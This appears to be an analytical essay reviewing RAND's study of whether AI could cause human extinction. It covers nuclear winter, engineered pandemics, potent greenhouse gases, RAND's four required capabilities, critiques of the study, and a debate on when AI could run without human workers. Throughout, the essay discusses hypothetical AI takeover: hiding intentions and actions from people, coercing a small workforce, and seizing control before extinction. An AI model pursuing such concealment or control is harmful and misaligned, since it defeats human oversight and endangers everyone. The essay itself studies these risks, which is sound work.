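Nine countries together own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and RAND generously assumes that the AI launches them all. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 9,615 deployable warheads in June 2025. The largest war considered in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) uses only 2,000, partly because a country at war would probably keep about half its arsenal in reserve against other enemies.

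RAND judged that some people would probably survive even if every nuclear warhead were detonated. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The comparison with the asteroid doesn't settle much, because nobody knows how large an impact people could survive. Some scholars think groups of people would survive an impact of that size, while others think it would threaten extinction (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). A better test is how the soot would affect the food supply.

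Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that smoke sent by burning cities into the stratosphere, above the clouds, can stay there for years, spreading around the globe and blocking sunlight. Researchers commonly model a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and one between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes there. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, reports that cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years after the war. The world stores about nine months' worth of food, so today's population would exhaust these stores long before the coldest year.

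Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after the smaller war and more than 5 billion after the larger one. They assumed that international food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt very little. In 2024 Rivers and colleagues instead assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation, and concluded that people could prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths. Possible measures include moving crops to warmer regions, building greenhouses and growing seaweed.

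Jehn argues that people could produce enough food in a nuclear winter with present technology, and that the bottleneck would be trade and cooperation. This may be too optimistic about production, because Jehn wrote with help from a group that develops emergency foods, and nobody has yet calibrated crop models for such dim light. But the concern about trade is well founded. Export bans spread from country to country during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, which was a far smaller shock.

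Scientists disagree most about whether the soot would reach the stratosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily obtain the data and code behind the Los Alamos laboratory's results, but also that many of the severe forecasts come from a small group of researchers using the same simulations.

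The risk of nuclear winter depends heavily on how well modern cities burn. Published estimates of how well they burn range from values that would make nuclear winter impossible to values that would make it certain. Better maps of combustible material, such as *COMBUST* (2025), which covers buildings across most of the United States, should narrow that range. The National Academies committee, which reviewed the research without running any models of its own, found that scientists understand the climate's response to soot much better than they understand the fires or how society would react.

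This dispute hardly affects RAND's verdict, though it matters a great deal for nuclear war planning. Extinction is even less likely if the weapons laboratories are right. If the university researchers are right, billions of people could starve, but well over a billion would survive even in Xia and colleagues' worst case. Some survivors would probably be on islands far from the fighting. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies how New Zealand might feed itself in a nuclear winter without foreign trade.

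This conclusion would be wrong only if a nuclear war had worse effects than either camp predicts. Such effects are hard to rule out because researchers have studied the longer term much less. Most climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, and there is little modern work on ecosystems, though one study suggests a mass extinction of species. The National Academies' review did not cover radioactive fallout.

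Improved modelling of the chemistry recently raised the estimated ozone loss after the smaller war from about 25 to about 40 per cent, which shows how much a forecast can change. Losing ozone lets in more ultraviolet light, which Xu and colleagues estimate would cause at most 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the following century. The famine would kill far more people, though Xu and colleagues did not estimate the damage that ultraviolet light would do to crops and wild animals.

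Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the National Academies committee urged future studies to concentrate on realistic wars and give less attention to extreme cases. That is good advice for governments, but testing whether a nuclear war could kill everyone requires studying the extreme cases.

RAND's conclusion also applies only to the weapons that exist now. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* reaches the same conclusion, but its author agreed to limit the claim to present risks after an objection that countries could build more weapons. The world had over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, so today's 12,000 is not a hard limit. An AI that already ran a robot economy could build more.

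Such an AI might also still be operating after the war. The optimistic food studies assume that countries would cooperate, and RAND's hypothetical AI would have strong reason to prevent that. RAND acknowledges that survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so a population large enough to recover might still die out later.

### Disease

RAND considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but only if the disease is not natural. The influenza of 1918 and the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas both left many survivors. The influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and one estimate cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins is that the colonists' diseases killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas.

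Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

According to RAND, a few thousand people could be enough for humanity to recover. A disease that spared only one person in a million would still leave 8,200 survivors.

Where the survivors would be matters at least as much as these totals. If one person in ten thousand survived a disease at random, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors. Most would have lost their families, and no one would be running the water or power supply. A remote island that the disease never reached might have far fewer than 820,000 people, but its farms, boats and families would be intact.

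RAND treats isolation as the main obstacle to an AI killing everyone with a disease. It accepts that an engineered disease could in principle be almost always fatal, but even one that killed everyone it infected would spare the people it never reached. Once people recognised such a pandemic, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need another way to kill them. As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

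Other experts also disagree about the risk from engineered disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one study that calls the probability of extinction from such a disease "extremely low", and an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Both are judgements, since no disease has ever come close to killing everyone. An attacker would have to overcome the laboratory and production obstacles that past weapons programmes met, and also reach isolated people.

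### Climate change

RAND argues that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that were still habitable, if necessary near the poles. Most of the scholars reviewed by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree that the direct risk of extinction is very low, but one group calls the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". According to one model, a type of cloud that cools the Earth could break up at about three times today's concentration of carbon dioxide, adding another 8°C of warming.

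Industry can already make large quantities of gases that trap much more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole planet too hot for people to live on. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and saying that it might disprove the report's hypothesis.

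Dispersal protects people in RAND's nuclear war and disease cases, but it would not protect them in the climate change case, because even the poles would become too hot. The energy limits on industry would not help much either, because greenhouse gases trap heat that comes from the Sun, whereas heating the Earth with waste heat would require generating all the energy first.

An attacker would still have to build an industry on that scale and keep it secret, even though many people would notice the factories, raw materials, power and workers it required. According to RAND, the AI would have to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects, and the warming would be especially hard to hide because thousands of scientists would be measuring it. RAND also acknowledges that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

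RAND has therefore shown that people or machines could make the Earth uninhabitable if they had enough industry and were left alone for long enough, but not that AI makes this much easier. An AI that could run such an industry for years without anyone stopping it would already be close to taking over.

### The four capabilities

From the three cases, RAND drew up a list of four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction:

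- the aim of causing it;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed. These requirements are not independent safeguards, though, because an AI that was very good at persuasion could use it to gain control of physical systems, then use those systems to build machines that replaced its human maintainers. Vermeer accepts that somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

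The first requirement is the most contested. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without an explicit intention to harm people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly says that a sudden loss of control requires an AI competent enough to carry out a disastrous plan, but not one that means to cause disaster.

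RAND's claim that extinction would require intent is reasonable for the cases it studied. After a pandemic, somebody would have to hunt down isolated communities, and making hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas in secret would have to be deliberate. But waste heat from an automated economy that kept growing could make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it, if people had lost the power to stop the growth.

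Because the AI would need to carry out further attacks, it would have to be able to operate without people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would stop working when civilisation collapsed, leaving some people alive. Even an AI that had no goal of surviving would have to keep working long enough to find the survivors.

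### Control first, extinction later

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply to RAND. Its main objection is that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had gained control in the same way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period.

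The example shows that an attacker can take control of a country with few deaths, but doing so still took large resources. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army, and the bombing forced a surrender because more bombing would clearly have followed. Allied armies from outside the country ended the occupation in 1945. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to win it everywhere, or at least leave nobody outside its control strong enough to reverse it.

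The second half of the argument is stronger. The physical obstacles RAND describes mostly make it hard to kill everyone while people are free to hide, isolate themselves and fight back. If people had permanently lost that freedom, an AI could take as long as it needed. An expert essay collected by Imagining the Digital Future suggests that people might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. Low birth rates alone would take much longer. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would take 21 generations, or about 600 years, to fall from 8.2 billion to 4,000. But limits on energy, materials or manufacturing would not prevent such a decline.

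RAND can fairly answer that it set out to test only extinction. Vermeer says that global catastrophe and social collapse were not enough to count, and RAND published a separate study of how to respond when people lose control of an AI, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). A narrow question is easier to answer well, and it avoids the ambiguity of the word "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the word means extinction to some people and the loss of control to others. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "human extinction or an equivalently bad outcome", depending on how the question was worded.

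But this answer justifies only the choice of question, not the broader conclusion that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, since an AI that had already taken control would face fewer obstacles. RAND's recommendations have the same limitation. Vermeer rejects halting AI development and proposes fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. Each would make an attack harder, whatever the attacker's motives, but all depend on governments still controlling their own weapons, factories and laboratories.

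The Observatory also objects that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is true, and RAND itself notes that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that none would have to kill everyone by itself. Some readers of the reply asked why the Observatory had not named a method that RAND missed. An example would have strengthened the objection, but even without one, three cases can only show how difficult those three would be and cannot support a conclusion about every possible case.

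A third objection, from the Observatory, is that RAND's disease scenario requires robots in widespread use, when an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. This is only partly fair, because the passages quoted by The Sociable allow for either human helpers or capable robots. RAND argues that human helpers would become unavailable as the pandemic spread. Hired people might therefore remove the need for robots at the start of an attack, but they would be much less useful at the end, when the AI still had to reach isolated communities and keep its own power stations running.

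RAND's analysis therefore counts most heavily against stories in which an AI kills everyone in a single attack, before it controls much of the physical world. It counts much less against *AI 2027*, where the AI already has all four capabilities by the time it attacks.

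## Expert disagreement: could AI keep running without people

RAND's fourth requirement for extinction is that an AI could keep operating with nobody to maintain it. AI depends on people for electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. To keep running without people, an AI would have to wait until machines could supply all three. Experts' guesses at how long that would take range from under five years to never.

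Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, factories, power stations and robots. The robots would have to repair all this equipment just to keep the systems running. More efficient software might at first fit extra copies onto the same chips, but further growth would require mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building somewhere to run them.

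The result of this test depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to run power stations would fail the test if people still ran them. Cotra expects a short delay between AI being able to do such work and AI doing it, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

Her standard is stricter than the argument from dependence requires. An AI would not need to know how to make chips on the day people disappeared, as long as its existing machines lasted until it had learned. So it also matters how long those machines would run without people to maintain them.

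### Power stations and data centres without staff

One power-plant engineer estimated this for an unlikely reason. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, answered a newspaper reader who wanted to know how long a power company would keep supplying him if most people turned into zombies. If the staff vanished within a few hours, Una expected North American plants to last about this long:

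| Type of plant | Running time with nobody at the controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | A critical alarm needs a response every 1–3 hours, and the indoor coal store holds about a day's supply at most |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | a few days to a week | Some event eventually requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | days or weeks | Equipment fails |

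The grid would fail sooner than most of the plants, because one failure can set off others. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were at work. Una expected that without operators, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within a day.

These are informal guesses, and they are old. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote, and it supplies much less now. The guesses also assume an empty control room, so they fit poorly if AI systems could answer the alarms. Una's second scenario, in which operators have some warning and stay at work, is a better guide to that case. Fuel then becomes the main problem. Coal plants have 45 to 60 days' supply, nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling, and dams could run until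 some essential part wore out. The one-day figure therefore applies to an AI that had not taken over the controls, while one that had might keep some of its power for months if nothing broke that needed repair by hand.

Data centres have their own backup power. Practical Engineering (2022) explains that most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours, and that data centres often have a generator as well. Some new AI data centres produce all their own electricity, so they don't depend on the grid but have more machinery to maintain. For Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), reporters interviewed more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said that the physical stresses were evident. AI computing makes power demand rise and fall faster than most equipment can tolerate, and several of the experts described small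 gas engines whose cranks had snapped off. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors still know little about how reliable off-grid sites are. These failures happened while people were there to fix them. No one knows how long an AI data centre would run without repair crews, but these reports make it seem unlikely that one would last for years.

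### Cotra and Lee

In 2026, Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI would become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee saw less than a 10 per cent chance of that within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

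Cotra and Lee first disagreed about why humanoid robots are still so little use. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, as it was with self-driving cars, in which case an update could make every existing robot useful at once. Lee puts more of the blame on hardware, especially the hands. Engineers would then have to design better hands and build factories to make them.

Remote control partly tests a robot's body separately from its software, because a person supplies the mind. If the robot completes a task this way, its body is capable of that task. Binder cites a newspaper trial in which an operator in a virtual-reality headset used a humanoid called NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle and fold laundry. That is better than Lee's description might suggest, but it is all light work. Failures are harder to interpret, since the operator feels almost nothing through the robot's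 fingers.

Lee's second objection concerns repair. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind the robots has grown a great deal since, but they are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects reliability and maintenance are part of the reason. He contrasts a robot that needs repairs after a few days with a human body, which can work for decades.

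Whether robots could sustain themselves depends heavily on how long they run between breakdowns and how much work each repair takes. Suppose a robot runs for 168 hours (a week) before it breaks. If repairing it takes 17 hours of other robots' work, including making the spare parts, about a tenth of all robot labour goes on repairs. If repairing it takes 168 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair each other. Such robots could not keep themselves running without people, though a company with human mechanics could still find them worth buying.

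Cotra asked whether a steady trend in robot production, once it existed, would be safe to extrapolate. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably as output grows, but he did not think reliability improves as predictably. His example was Waymo, the driverless taxi company. About ten years ago its software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

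### How many people would still be needed

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine a later stage with millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who would do odd jobs. Lee can't imagine this, because those jobs are scattered all over the world. If robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there for the other 1 per cent, and the same goes for telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces. On this view, the number of people needed depends on how many places still need someone, so it falls much more slowly than the hours people work.

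Machines that look fully automatic can also have people behind them. Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes what happened to Waymo's taxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The cars got past more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. Nobody would call this skilled labour, but a taxi with an open door isn't going anywhere. (Waymo has since said that it is changing the software so that the cars act more decisively in a power cut.)

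### The knowledge inside chip factories

Lee's last objection is about tacit knowledge. Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. A lack of the same kind of knowledge delayed the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan.

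Cotra has two answers. Companies will train AI systems on this work before anyone disappears, because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. And AI may become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on whether automating the staff would be profitable. Lee doubts that it would speed up a chip factory much, because he expects that machines already do most of the routine work and people are there largely to fix them. If so, the profit motive is weaker than Cotra supposes, and the work still to be automated is the difficult part. But his thought experiment assumes worse conditions than her forecast, since it removes the experts before anyone has learned from them. If companies spent ten years recording the experts' work for profit,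 an AI would have far more than textbooks to learn from.

Cotra also allows that AI might keep running without people even if it had few robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something like this, but thinks it could take decades. Evidence about robot hands and gearboxes has no bearing on this part of their disagreement.

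### How much of the work needs hands

In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder examined the question of robot bodies task by task. He began with his model of an economy that exists only to reproduce itself, which leaves out waiters, doctors and teachers but keeps builders, machinists and mechanics. He then took the activities involved in each occupation from O*NET, a database of American jobs, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. Finally, he sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

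| Kind of task | Share of the work | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would disappear or that someone could do remotely | about 53% | AI with no body |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone carrying them |
| Moving about and handling things | 33% | Robot bodies |

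Half of the work in the last row takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another 32 per cent happens outdoors. The remaining 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the work, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder expects this to be the hardest to automate, since no two breakdowns are quite the same and they often happen in cramped places.

The shares depend on how tasks were sorted, and some of that sorting is impressionistic. Binder admits that he did not grade each construction task by how close anyone has come to automating it. He also assumes that AI can already do all remote work as well as people. Even then, he guesses that today's machines could not do a few per cent of tasks, especially working by feel where nobody can see and handling floppy things such as cables.

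If AI can't do a few per cent of the work, that hardly matters to Binder's argument about growth, since people would still be there to do it. But AI isn't self-sufficient if even one essential task in a power station needs a person, however small that task's share of the total. Binder's breakdown therefore supports his own forecast of rapid growth better than it supports Cotra's date.

The number of robots needed does not seem to explain the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Suppose 30 million people now sustain the world's AI systems and a third of their work is manual, or the work of 10 million people. If each robot replaced four workers by running day and night, as Binder assumes, 2.5 million robots would be enough. At the rates that Denain and Rivière consider achievable or plausible after a demand shock, factories would build that many in roughly two to three and a half years. This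 rough estimate starts from Cotra's guess, and Lee would object that it ignores breakdowns. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to explain the gap between Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty.

It does make another of her forecasts seem too fast. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outdo the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s, and that it might need only another year or two to run the whole chain from raw materials to chips.

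Binder expects engineers to eliminate the remaining manual work through better design. A robot could remove a whole module and take it to a bench, instead of reaching behind a panel for one loose connector, and new equipment could have fittings made for robots. This is sensible for factories that haven't been built yet, but an AI that lost its human workforce early would have to use existing equipment, which was designed for human hands.

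### Brooks on touch

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that robot makers are trying to teach hands with the wrong data. Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids mainly on videos of people doing things, hoping to repeat what worked for speech, images and language, where computers learned from enormous collections of examples. But Brooks points out that engineers already knew how to record and transmit the right signals in those cases. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

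People depend heavily on touch. The smooth skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She fumbles several attempts, drops a match, fails to pick it up from the table and takes four times as long.

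Binder agrees that the human hand is remarkable but thinks this has little practical importance, since most industrial work doesn't need one. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye. Amputees farm, weld and work on building sites with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. A machine doesn't have to hold a welding torch, because an engineer can bolt the torch to its arm.

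The match experiment fits either view. The woman did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person but worked all 168 hours of the week would do as much as someone working 42. But she had lost feeling only at her fingertips, and she had a lifetime's practice using her hands. The amputees are better evidence for Binder because they do real jobs with far less sensation. They also have human brains, though, so the example works only if AI can provide equally good control.

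Recent robots provide evidence for both sides. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published a list of manual challenges in 2025, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Brooks cited the list as a measure of how much robots cannot do. Within a few months, Physical Intelligence's machines had done most of it with cameras and simple grippers, which should count against Brooks's view that touch is essential. Holson has since written a harder list, and no robot has completed it. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a commercial hand with over 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about as many as a person has. Its maker, Sharpa, still concedes that general dexterity is lacking, so adding sensors is evidently not enough if the robot hasn't learned to use them.

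Brooks and Binder disagree partly because they are discussing different machines. Brooks disputes the claim that a humanoid could soon do any human job without changes to the job, and decades of disappointing results with robot hands support him. Binder's argument requires only a collection of machines that can run redesigned factories, which is a lower bar. A self-sufficient AI would need machines somewhere between the two. It could redesign a great deal, but until it finished, it would have to maintain a world built for people.

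### A takeover that keeps people at work

Full self-sufficiency comes late in all of these forecasts, and an AI could become dangerous well before then. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three milestones. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the machines would do more harm than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

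Farming has not reached even the first milestone. Losing machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent, but yields would fall to zero without people, because tractors need people to operate them. Cotra suspects that AI research may already be close to adequacy. AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants, is further off. Adequacy in production would make AI minimally self-sufficient.

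Cotra and Lee agree that before AI could keep running without people, it could keep running with the help of people who had little expertise. These workers could wear cameras and earpieces and do the physical work while an AI told them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could take over all the work at a reasonable cost, though he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse.

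Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Almost none of the physical limits on robots, factories and energy would delay such a takeover, because the mines, power stations, chip plants and workers already exist. Not all of the workers would have to be threatened into obeying. Someone who maintains turbines may never learn whose interests the electricity serves, and would have a reason to keep coming to work as long as the wages arrived.

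In this kind of takeover, tens of millions of people in essential jobs could shut the AI down by refusing to work, if they knew what was happening and enough of them acted together. That protection weakens as the AI needs fewer people. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, it could rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had joined willingly. Binder similarly argues that human rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and could ignore them more easily if machines replaced them in both roles.

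### What the forecasts are worth

Nobody can yet check Cotra's or Lee's forecast, because her ten-year window runs to 2036 and his median estimate is in the 2070s. Their arguments are more useful than their percentages, which mostly reflect how much weight each gives to the recent speed of AI progress and to the long history of robots arriving later than predicted.

Brooks is one of the few people with a public record on robotics. In January 2018 he published dated predictions, and he has scored them every January since. In his 2026 scorecard, he judged that they had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. In August he settled seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. One open prediction is that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

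That is a better record than most commentators can show, but Brooks scores his own predictions, and he judged those seven before their dates had passed. In many of them, he also predicts only that something will not happen before a certain year, so he is right whether progress is slow or very slow. The predictions are good evidence that robots tend to arrive later than their makers promise, but they don't help much in choosing between a delay of ten years and one of fifty.

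Brooks's newer forecast is a more precise test. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", when Cotra's ten years end. Brooks and Cotra could both be right only if AI could sustain itself with clumsy hands, as Binder's argument suggests, or without using hands at all.

Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and receive scores, has launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. These were among the site's open questions on robots in early December 2026:

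| Question | Current estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By what date could a general-purpose robot put up a small house unaided? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
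| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

So few people took part that one or two confident newcomers could change some of these numbers a lot. More people forecast whether a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus showed a 74 per cent chance based on 112 forecasters, up from 45 per cent the previous October. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers household robots, and its 23 forecasters expected sales of about 3.5 million before 2031.

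The house-building question comes closest to testing self-sufficiency, but is still far from doing so. A robot could build a house from timber, nails and wiring that people had made, and still need a person to replace its worn-out joints. None of these questions covers repair costs or how long a factory can run with nobody in it.

Cotra and Lee would both track the number and quality of humanoid robots that companies make, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and ease of repair. But if factories filled up with specialised robots while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, whereas Lee would take it as a sign that people were still doing the last 1 per cent. As a more direct measure, Cotra has proposed mapping the whole chain that produces AI, counting the people it cannot do without, and repeating the count over time.
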